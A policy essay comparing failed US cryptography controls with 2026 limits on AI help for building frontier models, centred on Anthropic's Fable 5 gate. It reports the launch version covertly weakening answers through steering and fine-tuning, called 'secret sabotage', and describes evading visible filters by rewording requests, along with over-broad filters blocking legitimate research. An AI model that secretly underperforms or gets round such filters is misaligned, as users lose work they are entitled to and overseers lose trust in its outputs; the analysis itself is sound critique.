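# What the failed controls on cryptography suggest about restricting AI help with building AI models

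## The two sets of restrictions and how to judge them

Cryptography is the use of mathematics to keep information secret or to show that nobody has altered it. Until the 1970s it was used mostly by armies, diplomats and intelligence agencies. Then banks, companies and eventually individuals began to need it, and the United States government tried to stop the strongest forms from spreading, above all to other countries. Between the mid-1970s and 2000 it used secrecy orders, export licences, deliberately weakened products and a scheme for storing copies of users' keys. It gave up most of these in January 2000. In 2026 American officials and companies turned to similar tools to limit who can use the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and who can use them to build more such systems. Whether the older episode is a useful guide to the newer one depends on how each restriction works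 and what counts as success.

### Cryptography and the rules on it

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The key is a number, stored as a string of bits (ones and zeros). The scrambling method is usually public, so secrecy depends on the key alone. An eavesdropper with no better method can try every possible key, and each extra bit doubles that work. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. A computer that tests a million a second, as an ordinary home machine could in 2004, can try them all in under two weeks. At 56 bits, the length in the US government's own standard from the 1970s, the same machine would need about 2,300 years, and at 128 bits the search is infeasible for anyone. An official who caps the key length is therefore deciding fairly precisely who can read the traffic. Under a 40-bit cap, an agency with a room full of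 fast computers can read it easily, while a curious neighbour mostly cannot.

With ordinary encryption, both sides need the same key, so they have to find a way to share it. Public-key cryptography, which Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University introduced in 1976, removes that need. Each person has a pair of keys, publishes one and keeps the other private. Only the private key can decrypt what a stranger encrypts with the published one, so two people who have never met can write to each other securely. Online shopping and banking rely on this.

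The difference between source code and object code also matters for the law. Programmers write software as source code, which is text that a trained person can read. A compiler then turns it into object code, the instructions that a processor runs and that hardly anyone can read. Source code can go anywhere text can, including on a T-shirt. In *Because We Can*, Weeraman (2026) recalls receiving a T-shirt in Sri Lanka about 25 years ago from OpenBSD, a free operating system, with the complete source code of a cipher on the back. Programmers in Germany had written the code. He points out that US law would have classed it as a weapon if Americans had written it.

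These were the main American controls:

| Year | Control | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 | Munitions listing | Congress passes the Arms Export Control Act, under which the State Department licenses encryption exports as it does weapons |
| 1978 | Secrecy orders | The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts and decodes foreign communications, imposes one on a Wisconsin professor's patent application |
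| 1992 | 40-bit limit | The government agrees to quick approval for exported mass-market software with keys of up to 40 bits |
| 1993 | Clipper chip | The White House proposes an encryption chip for telephones whose keys the government can obtain |
| 1996 | State to Commerce | President Clinton moves commercial encryption from the State Department's munitions list to the Commerce Department's export rules |
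| 2000 | Liberalisation | The Commerce Department lets companies export encryption of any key length to most customers |

The secrecy order appears in the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a study of the whole policy. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2000) dates the liberalisation to 14 January 2000 and reports that the computer industry saw it as a victory. Diffie was one of the inventors of public-key cryptography, and both he and Landau worked for a computer maker, Sun Microsystems. The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations (EAR) still govern exports of civilian and "dual-use" (both civilian and military) goods, software and technology.

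### Frontier models and help with building them

The AI systems at issue are large language models. Such a model is a mathematical function with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers train it by having computers process huge quantities of text and adjust the weights little by little until the model predicts the text well. The trained weights are saved as a file, and anyone who has the file, knows how the weights fit together and has enough computers can run the model or train it further for another purpose.

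A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability of its time. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) uses the term for the largest general-purpose systems, such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. A model that was at the frontier two years ago is ordinary now, so any rule that uses the term has to account for that change.

People can use these models in two ways. With hosted access, they send requests over the internet to a model whose weights stay on the provider's computers, so the provider can record or refuse a request or close the account. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights and run them. The Chinese company Moonshot AI announced an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion weights, Kimi K3, in July 2026 and scheduled the download for later that month. Once people have downloaded the weights, no one can recall them, just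 as a government could not recall a cipher once people had printed it on T-shirts.

AI-assisted model development means using one AI model to help build another. An engineer might ask a model to write training code, find out why a training run went wrong, or help design a chip. Much of this work looks like any other programming. In this report, a development gate is any rule or technical filter that limits who can get such help with frontier models. Anthropic has put one on its Claude Fable 5 model.

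People might want a gate for several reasons. If models speed up the building of better models, and those speed it up again, capabilities may grow faster than people can test them or agree on rules. A company that could not reach the frontier alone might get there with a leading model's help, and it might take less care over testing and security than the leader did. Governments also worry about rival states. Woodward and Rogoyski note that two countries, in practice the United States and China, control about ninety per cent of the computing power behind frontier systems, and officials in each have reason not to want the other's engineers to work faster.

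A restriction that addresses one of these worries may do nothing about another. If a company restricts its customers while its own engineers use the model freely, careless developers may fall behind, but the leading company doesn't slow down. If a government bars foreigners, it may hamper a rival state without affecting a reckless domestic start-up. So we can't judge whether a restriction works until we know whom it is meant to restrain.

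### An old comparison

The parallel with cryptography is older than the restrictions. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) grew out of a February 2017 workshop in Oxford on how criminals and hostile states might misuse AI. Two of its 26 authors, Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, later helped to found Anthropic. According to an appendix, AI and cryptography both run on general-purpose hardware, consist of algorithms rather than physical objects, have a very wide range of legitimate uses, and can protect as well as harm. The group thought governments might therefore default to the controls they had used on cryptography, and that this was a path to avoid, or at least to take "very cautiously". They had in mind the trouble that states had met in regulating ciphers and network-security tools through the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among some forty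 countries on exports of arms and dual-use goods.

They were open to some restrictions, and proposed research on assessing risky work before publication and on commercial services that give customers a capability without the system behind it, in other words hosted access. They also asked how such a service could remain a useful safeguard once computing power and expertise had spread. And they warned developers against citing misuse as an excuse when the real motive was commercial competitiveness. That warning applies with some force to a development gate, because the people a leading company refuses to help build frontier models include its competitors.

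Six years later, Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, placed the encryption rules of the 1990s in a longer series, between the 1970s controls on powerful computers for the Soviet Union and the recent limits on advanced chips. Their lesson differed from the 2018 one. They argued that AI systems use the same kinds of software and hardware as other computing, so nobody can restrict these parts without hampering ordinary computing. They wanted controls on training data instead, because that is what sets a model apart. They also thought guarding the weights was futile, because attackers can extract training data and some of a model's parameters just by querying it.

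The comparison with encryption controls came back in June 2026, when the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its two newest models. The directive was in force from 12 to 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Directive to suspend access to Anthropic models Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). On 18 June the digital-rights group EFF, which had challenged the encryption export rules in the 1990s, argued that limits on access to AI models raise the same constitutional and free-speech concerns. Ten days later Sherman (2026) argued in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* that export controls on intangible goods such as software and data have fared far worse than controls on physical ones. EFF's claim is about whether the controls are lawful and Sherman's is about whether they work, so either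 could be true without the other.

Both writers were responding to an order that barred a class of people from using entire models. A development gate is narrower, since customers can still use the model but can't get its help with one kind of work, and a company can impose it without any law. The history of cryptography controls may still apply, but each control has to be checked separately.

### Four measures

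A single verdict is too crude to describe what the cryptography controls did while they lasted, so it is better to judge them by four measures. The common view that the controls failed, and Weeraman's claim that the cryptographers won, may be right about the politics, but they leave open what effects the controls had.

The test of denial is whether the target got the capability from any source, including a substitute for the controlled product. Schneier (1999), in *International Cryptography*, describes how American officials first argued that no cryptographic products were available outside the United States. When several studies found hundreds of them, the officials argued instead that the foreign products were no good. Schneier, a cryptographer and a critic of the controls, called this nonsense. The officials' second argument was at least relevant, though, because a substitute can be worse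 than the original, and testers can measure how much worse. Woodward and Rogoyski report such a test for AI. British and American government evaluators gave Kimi K3 41 tasks in exploiting software flaws. It reached the most severe outcome on none of them, while the most capable closed models averaged about twenty. The evaluators ran the American models with their safeguards off, and the tasks concerned hacking, so the result is little direct evidence about help with building models. It does show that someone whom a provider turns away may find a substitute that is much less capable.

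Delay is how long the target went without the restricted technology or used something worse. A control can fail at denial and still cause delay, as happened with web browsers in the late 1990s. Denial had failed, because a foreign company that wanted strong encryption could buy it from one of the suppliers that Schneier mentions. But American browser makers shipped most foreign customers an "export-grade" version with short keys until the rules changed in January 2000. Few people replace the encryption in their browser, so a foreign user who never looked for something better could spend years sending traffic that an agency with enough computers could read. The delay was close to nothing for the careful company, but it may have been as much as five years for the ordinary user, less whatever time that user would have taken to upgrade anyway.

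Brundage and colleagues expected a similar split in AI. They thought that limits on the spread of code would not fully stop well-resourced actors, who can turn to espionage, but that a combination of measures could reduce the risk from less capable ones. The value of a delay depends on what people do with the time. A five-year delay let an intelligence agency read a lot of mail. A few months may help a company patch software but do little for a government that needs three years to write a law.

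Visibility is whether the controller learned who was doing what. An exporter who applies for a licence has to describe the product and name the customer, so even an official who approves every application learns who is selling what to whom. A provider of hosted access has a record of requests, which is far more than anyone has for a downloaded model, but the record may lack the information a particular rule requires. In June 2026, Anthropic could not quickly tell its foreign users from its domestic ones, so it switched the two models off for everybody.

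Harm to legitimate users means harm to people the restrictions were not meant to stop. It includes lost sales and lost work, and it can include lost security. Short cryptographic keys, for example, exposed users to criminals as well as to the NSA. In a June 2026 open letter cited by EFF, security specialists complained that the directive kept defenders from using the best models to find flaws before attackers did. This measure is the easiest to neglect because the people who impose restrictions seldom suffer the harm.

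The four can conflict. A provider that refuses a request may send the customer to an open-weight model, where nobody keeps a record, and so be unable to observe the work that worried it. If the provider instead answers every request and keeps the logs, it learns a lot but withholds no help. Anthropic faced that choice when it decided how Fable 5 should respond to requests for help building a frontier model.

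## Anthropic's limits on help with building frontier models

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, the model still answered questions about how to build frontier models, but Anthropic had deliberately weakened the answers without telling users. Two days later, after an outcry, Anthropic replaced the hidden restriction with an open one. Both versions had the same purpose, so the episode is a rare chance to compare what a company gains and loses by hiding a restriction.

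### The hidden version

Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, but Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with extra safeguards and gave Mythos 5 only to vetted partners that defend critical software. Most of the safeguards are classifiers, separate AI systems that check each request. If a classifier detects an attempt to write malware, for example, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user sees a notice. Anthropic calls this a fallback.

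Anthropic handled help with frontier models differently at launch. Its *System Card* (2026) for the two models, a safety document, gives pretraining pipelines, distributed training infrastructure and the design of machine-learning accelerators as examples of work the company wanted to limit. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, and its pipeline is the software that collects, cleans and feeds in the text. Distributed training infrastructure splits one training run across thousands of chips, called accelerators, and keeps them synchronized.

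Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, reproduced the original wording in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. Anthropic named prompt modification, steering vectors and parameter-efficient fine-tuning as possible methods. Prompt modification changes the text that reaches the model, for instance by adding an instruction that the user never sees. Steering changes the model's activations, the long list of numbers that each layer computes from the text. Engineers look for a direction in those numbers that is associated with some trait, often by subtracting the average activations for one kind of text from the average for another. They then add a multiple of that direction while the model runs. If *h* is the list of activations, *v* the direction and *α* the strength, the next layer receives *h* + *αv* instead of *h*. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning leaves the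 original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones, which the provider can switch on for some requests only.

With any of these methods, the user still gets an answer from the model they chose, and the answer may look normal. The methods were hard to get right. Anthropic reports that early prototypes made Mythos 5 fail repeatedly at reasoning, in a way the company recorded as "apparent distress". The launched version did not raise the company's measures of such distress.

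Anthropic estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to Goldman (2026) in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*.

### The outcry and the change

Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, credits Jonathon Ready with drawing attention to the passage. Within hours AI researchers and policy specialists attacked it, including some who usually side with Anthropic on safety. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called it "secret sabotage" and thought it greatly strengthened the argument that safety talk is a cover for monopoly. Lambert accepted Anthropic's right to filter requests about hacking or biology openly, even if the filters were annoying. He objected to a model that became less intelligent without notice, and asked why Anthropic hadn't used a classifier here too. The LessWrong essay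 *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* defends the company's wish to keep others from building frontier models with its best system, but calls hiding the limits a serious mistake.

The complaint has a practical basis. An engineer debugging a training run who gets a bad suggestion from a usually good tool will probably blame the data or her own code and lose days. If the filter has flagged her by mistake, she can't appeal or switch to another model, because she doesn't know she was flagged.

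The hidden version was also hard to reconcile with the part of the system card where Anthropic assesses the risk that Claude might undermine research inside other well-funded AI developers. The safeguard deliberately did a mild form of this. Anthropic had added a footnote there about the alignment of models that had the first safeguards, and deleted it when it changed the safeguards.

On 10 June the company apologised. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Goldman. The system card was revised on 11 June and now describes a fallback that users are told about. In Anthropic's apps, Opus 4.8 answers flagged requests and a notice names the model. Developers who use the API, the interface for other software, get a refusal with a reason and can arrange for another model to take over. Customers had little chance to try the new version that month, because the Commerce Department's directive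 of 12 June led Anthropic to switch both models off.

### Why an open filter has to be broader

Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, reproduces a statement in which Anthropic explained why it first chose an invisible safeguard. Anthropic said it had wanted to launch quickly, and a visible safeguard takes time because users can probe it, so it has to be robust. It said a company can aim an invisible one more narrowly, release it sooner and affect fewer innocent users.

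The reasoning is sound but incomplete. Suppose a customer wants code that splits a pretraining run across ten thousand chips. If a notice appears, she can leave out the word "pretraining", describe the job as a physics simulation, or break it into small pieces, and keep trying until the notice stops appearing. To stop her, the filter has to catch the disguised requests too, and those look much like requests from people who do run physics simulations. With a hidden filter, she gets an answer every time and can't easily tell which wording worked. She could find out by asking about problems she has already solved, or by comparing the answers with those from Opus 4.8, but this is slow.

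Broad filters catch a lot. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of 89 command-line tasks, 20.9% of Fable 5's trials set off a safeguard and finished on Opus 4.8. Fable scored 84.3%, against 88% for Mythos 5, which has no such filters. Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic the month before, thought the launch safeguards were "a little too trigger-happy". Hacking and biology filters probably caused most of these switches, so the figures are of little use for estimating how many machine-learning engineers the new filter stops by mistake.

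Anthropic has since begun to discourage probing by charging for it as well. According to its developer guide, *Refusals and fallback*, a customer pays for a request that the frontier-development filter blocks even if the model has produced no output, and the request counts against the customer's usage limits. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens (a token is a word or part of one), a 400-token question costs less than half a cent, so someone rewording a short question by hand will hardly notice. An attempt that includes a hundred thousand tokens of source code costs a dollar, so a thousand such attempts cost $1,000. The charge therefore deters little besides automated probing with long files.

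The company says it charges only in categories where it measures few false positives, and as of September 2026 frontier development was one of them. If that is right, the open filter harmed innocent users less than Anthropic had feared in June. But a false positive here means a blocked request that Anthropic did not intend to block, so a request from a university group building a large training system doesn't count as one if it fits the description exactly.

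### What a flagged customer loses

How much help the fallback withholds depends on how much better Fable 5 is than Opus 4.8. In the June system card, Fable 5 solved 80% of the problems on SWE-bench Pro, which tests repairs to real software, and Opus 4.8 solved 69%. On the hardest part of FrontierCode, another programming test, they scored 29% and 13%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored lower than both, with 59% and 6% on the two tests.

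Neither test covers work on pretraining pipelines. FrontierSWE comes closer, with 17 tasks that include machine-learning research such as designing new optimizers, the rules that adjust a model's weights during training. The models had 20 hours for each task. Fable 5's average rank was 2.1, compared with 3.3 for Opus 4.8 and 3.9 for GPT-5.5 (lower is better).

So a rival whose request triggered the filter in June lost a good part of what was new in Fable 5, but still got help about as good as anything on general sale before 9 June. By the test of denial the restriction is partial, and it is better thought of as a delay that lasts until an unrestricted model, from Anthropic or anyone else, is as good as Fable 5 at the same work.

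### The reasons for the gate

Anthropic took its main reason for the limits from a risk report it had published in February 2026. The company worried about speeding up AI development as a whole and helping other developers build systems as risky as its own "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards". It said it was uncertain how severe these risks were.

Anthropic's own assessment of Mythos 5 explains some of that uncertainty. In the original passage, Anthropic justified the gate by the ability of recent models to accelerate their own development. Elsewhere in the document, it concluded that Mythos 5 was not close to replacing its researchers and engineers, especially the senior ones, and that AI had not caused a sustained doubling of its pace of progress. Tests by METR, an outside evaluator, supported these conclusions. The two positions are compatible, since a model that speeds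 up research by much less than a factor of two can still be worth restricting, but they make the gate a precaution against a danger that Anthropic did not think had arrived. The company took the same precaution with Claude Opus 5.5 in September, although Anthropic (2026) reports in its Transparency Hub that this model, too, was below its threshold for automating research.

Anthropic also cited its contracts. Its terms already forbid customers to use Claude to develop competing models, and such clauses are common. By 2025 OpenAI's terms barred customers from using its models' output to develop competing ones, and Google had a similar clause for developers who use its Gemini models. These clauses are development gates too, but a company that relies on one alone has to discover a breach before it can act. Wired reported in August 2025 that Anthropic had found such a breach and withdrawn OpenAI's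 access to Claude, because OpenAI's technical staff had been using Anthropic's coding tools shortly before the launch of GPT-5. OpenAI replied that testing rivals' models was standard industry practice, and Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluation.

A company can close an account if it knows who holds it, but a developer that signs up through a front company or uses someone else's account is harder to catch. That may be why Anthropic wrote that a filter avoids helping "the actors most willing to violate these terms". The filter works on the content of a request, whoever sends it, which makes it more robust than a contract. It also means that a safety laboratory and a reckless start-up are treated alike.

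National security was a further reason for the restrictions, according to it-daily's *AI safety controls become transparent*, which reported that Anthropic left them unchanged after the apology. Anthropic has published less about this reason, but one clue is that its current list of blocked tasks includes writing kernels for "certain non-standard chips". A kernel is a small program that makes a chip carry out one operation, such as multiplying two large tables of numbers, and the speed of a training run depends heavily on its kernels. Developers who use Nvidia's chips can mostly rely on existing kernels. Those who use other chips often have to write their own, and they include Chinese companies, which can't get Nvidia's best products because of American export controls. A wish to slow these companies would explain the item, but Anthropic doesn't define "non-standard" or give a reason, and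 a Californian start-up with a new chip would need the same help.

### Objections

The chips example shows how hard it is to separate frontier development from other work. The code that spreads a calculation over many processors is much the same for a language model as for a weather forecast, and a classifier can't determine from a request how many chips the customer owns. Officials could enforce a 40-bit limit on encryption by checking the key length, but Anthropic has no comparable number to check, and it concedes in its developer guide that harmless machine-learning work can trigger the filter. The filter also checks everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a user may trigger it with a document she has merely opened. After the app switches her to the weaker model, it keeps her there for the rest of the conversation unless she changes back, and it may switch her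 again if the offending text is still there.

These limits affect researchers outside the big companies most. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, complained that the model would refuse to help with AI for cancer and become "a bit dumb" on the AI part of work on Alzheimer's disease. He was conflating two filters. The biology filter does cover much of drug design, and Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* advises professional biologists against using Fable 5 and 5.1 for now. The frontier-development filter is much narrower, and a laboratory that trains a modest model on medical scans should rarely trigger it. Lambert's case is harder to dismiss, because he builds language models professionally and in the open. Anthropic has responded to such complaints by saying that the filter should not affect the vast majority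 of AI research. This may well be true, but the few researchers it does affect include those who build open models, the main alternative for people who don't want to depend on a company like Anthropic. Lambert reported that the episode had given his colleagues in that field a shared motivation.

The limits may also have a commercial motive, which Brundage and colleagues warned about in 2018. Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public about a week before the launch, and its own wording gives grounds for suspicion. In the safety discussion it refers to developers with weaker safeguards, but in the developer guide it explains the block as a restriction on "competing AI models" under its commercial terms, and a heading in the system card calls the feature its "competitive use safeguards". The LessWrong essay accepts that the motive may be partly commercial but considers it legitimate, since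 no company has to help its rivals.

Anthropic's treatment of other sensitive subjects gives some evidence of its motive. Cybersecurity firms and life-science organisations can apply to verification programmes and, if they pass, use the models with fewer restrictions. Anthropic's help pages offer no such route for frontier development, although a developer could in principle show that its security and testing are as good as Anthropic's. If Anthropic were worried only about careless developers, a verification programme would be the obvious solution. A concern with the overall pace of AI would justify refusing even careful rivals, but it would also be a reason for Anthropic to restrain itself.

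Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the research group Fast.ai, made that last point. In a post quoted by Fortune (2026), he proposed that the laboratory with the top-ranked model should agree not to use it for frontier work, while everybody else has access. "By definition, this means the frontier doesn't advance," he wrote. He is right that Anthropic benefits from the present arrangement. Its staff used Mythos 5 extensively before the model's release, and the examples in the system card include research on steering a new model.

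His conclusion doesn't follow, though. If the leader abstains and the others use its model, one of them will eventually overtake it. The frontier will then have advanced, and the new leader will have to abstain. Howard's rule would slow the front-runner and help everyone else catch up, which is a good remedy for the concentration of power that he also complained of. Whether it would slow the frontier depends on how far behind the others are. It would also give the strongest help to the careless developers who worry Anthropic, and outsiders couldn't easily check that the leader kept its promise. Anthropic's apology addressed the hiding but not his proposal. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, wanted the company simply to drop this category of refusals.

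### The newest models

Anthropic has kept the gate and extended it to a second line of models, with some changes to what it covers:

| Model | Requests about frontier development | What happens to them |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 at launch (9 June 2026) | Pretraining pipelines, distributed training infrastructure, accelerator design | Fable 5 gives a weakened answer, with no notice |
| Fable 5 after the revision (11 June 2026) | The same | Opus 4.8 answers, with a notice; the API refuses and gives a reason |
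| Fable 5 and 5.1 (autumn 2026) | Distributed training infrastructure, accelerator design, kernels for some non-standard chips | An Opus model answers, with a notice |
| Opus 5 | No filter | Opus 5 answers |
| Opus 5.5 (September 2026) | A small set, such as kernels for some accelerators | Opus 5 answers, with a notice |

The lists are only examples, so the absence of pretraining pipelines from the later ones doesn't prove that Anthropic now helps with them.

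It is less clear whether Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November, has the filter. The opening of Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) mentions safeguards for cybersecurity and biology but none for frontier development. This is weak evidence that Anthropic has dropped the filter, because the summary of its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 also mentions only those two subjects, and Fable 5.1 does have the filter.

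The entry for Opus 5 matters most for judging the gate. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes Opus 5 as better than Opus 4.8 across the board and confirms that it answers questions on frontier development without a fallback. A developer blocked on Opus 5.5 in December therefore gets better help than one blocked on Fable 5 in June, and can get the same help without triggering a filter by using Opus 5 directly.

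## Secrecy and review of research before publication

A filter like Anthropic's controls who can use a capability that already exists. Governments have also tried to intervene earlier, by keeping a discovery within the small group that made it. In principle this control takes the least effort, because there is no need for licences or filters if outsiders don't know about the discovery. The NSA tried it on academic cryptographers in the late 1970s and, according to several news reports, on AI companies in the autumn of 2026.

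### A letter and two secrecy orders

For a long time the NSA could keep cryptography secret with little effort, because most Americans who knew much about it worked for the government. Diffie and Hellman ended that in 1976 when they published a technique they had developed without seeing any secret material. The agency regarded the technique as classified anyway, according to an internal history that Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) quotes in Stanford's alumni magazine.

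In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which had published Hellman's papers and would soon host a conference where his group was to present more. Meyer warned that the IEEE and authors it published might be breaking arms export rules. "These modern weapons technologies, uncontrollably disseminated, could have more than academic effect," he wrote. He gave only his home address, but reporters at *Science* discovered that he worked for the NSA. A Senate committee later found that he had acted on his own initiative.

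Hellman took the letter to Stanford's lawyer, John Schwartz, who concluded that publishing was legal. A prosecutor would have had to argue that a conference talk was an arms export and then overcome the First Amendment. But Schwartz advised against letting students speak, because the university could defend a professor more easily. So on 10 October, two of Hellman's students stood on stage at Cornell while he presented their work. The government took no action. Courts did not consider prior restraint, a ban on speech before it happens, in cryptography cases until the 1990s.

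Hellman had earlier tried to avoid the quarrel by asking NSA staff which topics he should stay away from, but they wouldn't tell him. Any agency that guards a secret has this problem, because if it warns outsiders off a subject, it shows them where to look.

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office can order an applicant to keep an invention secret if a defence agency asks. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee, applied for a patent on an encryption device in October 1977. Six months later the office told him that describing it to anyone but federal agents could bring a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. Wallerstein (1982) recounts in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* that the office gave no reason, no end date and no instructions for appealing. Carl Nicolai and two other engineers in Seattle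 received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler they planned to sell.

The NSA was divided over the scrambler, according to a passage from its internal history that a reader quoted in a comment on Bruce Schneier's blog post *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021). The agency's researchers and the staff who protect American communications both opposed a secrecy order, and one senior official pointed out that Nicolai had combined well-known techniques in the public domain. The operations staff wanted the order, and the director, Admiral Bobby Ray Inman, chose to "err on the side of national security". Both cases caused an uproar in the press. The government withdrew Davida's order in June 1978 and Nicolai's that October.

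Secrecy orders apply only to inventors who seek a patent, so they could not stop Diffie and Hellman, who had already published. They also failed in 1978 against academics who could go to the newspapers and who were working on something other people already understood. The orders remained in use, however, with 5,915 in force at the end of fiscal year 2020, although the patent office had imposed only 45 that year.

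The agency also tried to influence research before it began, through grants. From 1977 the National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much of American academic science, sent cryptography proposals to the NSA for comment. This didn't work very well either. Ronald Rivest of MIT used one grant that the NSA had approved to develop RSA, the public-key system that he invented with Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman. According to the internal history, his proposal "was so general that the Agency did not spot the threat". In 1980 the NSA judged that publishing the results of new proposals from Rivest and Adleman would harm national security, and offered to discuss funding the work itself. Adleman protested because he feared that his research would end up classified. The NSF funded it instead, on condition that he show the foundation any sensitive results and wait up to sixty days before publishing.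 MIT objected to the same clause in Rivest's grant and negotiated a milder one.

### Voluntary review

Inman had become director on the day that Meyer wrote his letter. He went to California to ask the researchers why they cared about cryptography, since as far as he knew the only buyers outside governments were drug dealers. They told him that commercial computer systems would need it. He still worried that foreign governments would adopt ciphers that his agency couldn't read. His first idea was a law modeled on the Atomic Energy Act, which makes information about nuclear weapons secret no matter who discovers it. According to the internal history, the bill was "dead on arrival", because Congress and the Carter administration both wanted less Pentagon control over trade and universities.

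He turned to persuasion, arguing publicly in 1979 that unrestrained discussion of cryptology would damage the government's ability to intercept foreign messages and protect its own. The following year the American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists and the NSA's general counsel. The group rejected compulsory review, partly because its members had no security clearances and couldn't judge how much secrecy the agency needed.

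In 1981 the Public Cryptography Study Group proposed a voluntary review system. Authors would send a manuscript to the NSA when they sent it to a journal. The agency would return it promptly and explain any changes it wanted, as far as it could. An author who disagreed could go to a five-member committee, with two members chosen by the NSA's director and three by the President's science adviser. Nobody would have to make the changes, even after the committee's review.

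Davida wrote the group's only dissent. He doubted that anyone could separate basic research from knowledge that applies directly to real systems, and he feared that a voluntary system would be a first step towards a compulsory one.

By 1982, Wallerstein reports, the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and objected to two, and it reached an agreement with the authors in both cases. The field published fewer than a hundred papers a year, so the agency was seeing a good share of them with little burden on the authors. The low rate of objections may mean that few papers were dangerous, or that researchers didn't send in the dangerous ones. The NSA worried about a "blockbuster", a radical breakthrough that would reach a journal's referees before the agency had read it.

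The review system lasted about a decade. Inman recalled that it "fell apart" because the uses of cryptography had multiplied. It had depended on conditions that Wallerstein listed at the time and thought unusual: the field had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked with one another; the reviewing agency was an expert user of cryptography; and few papers raised problems.

The system did very little to keep knowledge from foreigners. The harm Inman had feared was slow to arrive, but that was because few people outside governments wanted encryption at first, so less foreign traffic became unreadable than the agency had projected. He later told Corrigan-Gibbs that if he were deciding again, he would ask how quickly the researchers could produce something that protected American companies.

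### Two secrets that fared differently

Voluntary review applied to people who wanted to publish. Discoveries by people willing to keep quiet are a better test of secrecy, and cryptography has two well-documented examples.

GCHQ, Britain's equivalent of the NSA, invented public-key cryptography before Diffie and Hellman did. James Ellis showed in 1970 that it was possible. In 1973 Clifford Cocks found a method that is essentially RSA, and in 1974 Malcolm Williamson found what we now call Diffie-Hellman key exchange. The Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast* records that the British called the technique "non-secret encryption". GCHQ kept the work secret until 1997 without a leak, but Diffie and Hellman published in 1976, and *Scientific American* described RSA in August 1977. Some 7,000 people wrote to MIT for the details. GCHQ's lead over the public was two to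 six years, depending on which step one counts from.

The second discovery was differential cryptanalysis, an attack on ciphers such as the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which IBM designed and the US government made its standard in the 1970s. DES scrambles a block of text in sixteen rounds, each using substitution tables that replace small groups of bits with others. An attacker who can get messages of her choice encrypted picks many pairs that differ in the same few bits and compares the results. Every possible difference between the two outputs would be equally likely with an ideal cipher, but in a weak one some differences appear far too often, and she can trace them back through the last round to work out part of the key. IBM's designers knew about the attack by 1974 and chose the tables in DES to resist it.

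IBM's designers couldn't explain the tables in the Data Encryption Standard without revealing the attack that the tables were built to resist. At a government workshop in September 1977, participants complained that IBM had not shared all its design criteria. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee, IBM replied that the NSA's testing had produced sensitive information that the agency had asked it not to discuss. Many outsiders suspected that the tables hid a back door. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir rediscovered the attack and published it around 1990, after it had been secret for some sixteen years. In 1994 Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers, confirmed that his team had known about it all along.

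In both cases, few people knew the secret and they did not want to reveal it, so the difference must lie with outsiders. Public-key cryptography solved a problem that companies and universities could foresee, and several people were working on it at once. Ralph Merkle had devised his own version in 1974. Outsiders also had a reason to look for the attack IBM had kept secret, since they distrusted the tables in its cipher, but hardly anyone had the skill to find it or enough good published ciphers to practise on. As the field grew in the 1980s, more people gained the skill and more good ciphers were published.

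The two discoveries also had different uses. A method that lets strangers communicate securely is of little use until strangers know about it, so an agency that hides it gives up most of the benefit. An attack is most useful to people who keep it secret. IBM had already built the defence into DES, so keeping the attack secret didn't expose that cipher's users, though it did leave other designers unaware of the danger. These are only two cases, and historians can study only the secrets that eventually came out.

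### The NSA and the AI companies in 2026

AI companies have begun to find cryptographic attacks themselves, and at first they published them. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, released in July 2026, described an improved attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and a new attack on a shortened version of AES, the cipher that replaced DES. Neither attack affected any system in use.

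On 2 December the NSA and two other federal bodies announced that American companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography now in use. The three bodies saw no immediate and widespread threat. But in a separate notice that day, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat", according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026).

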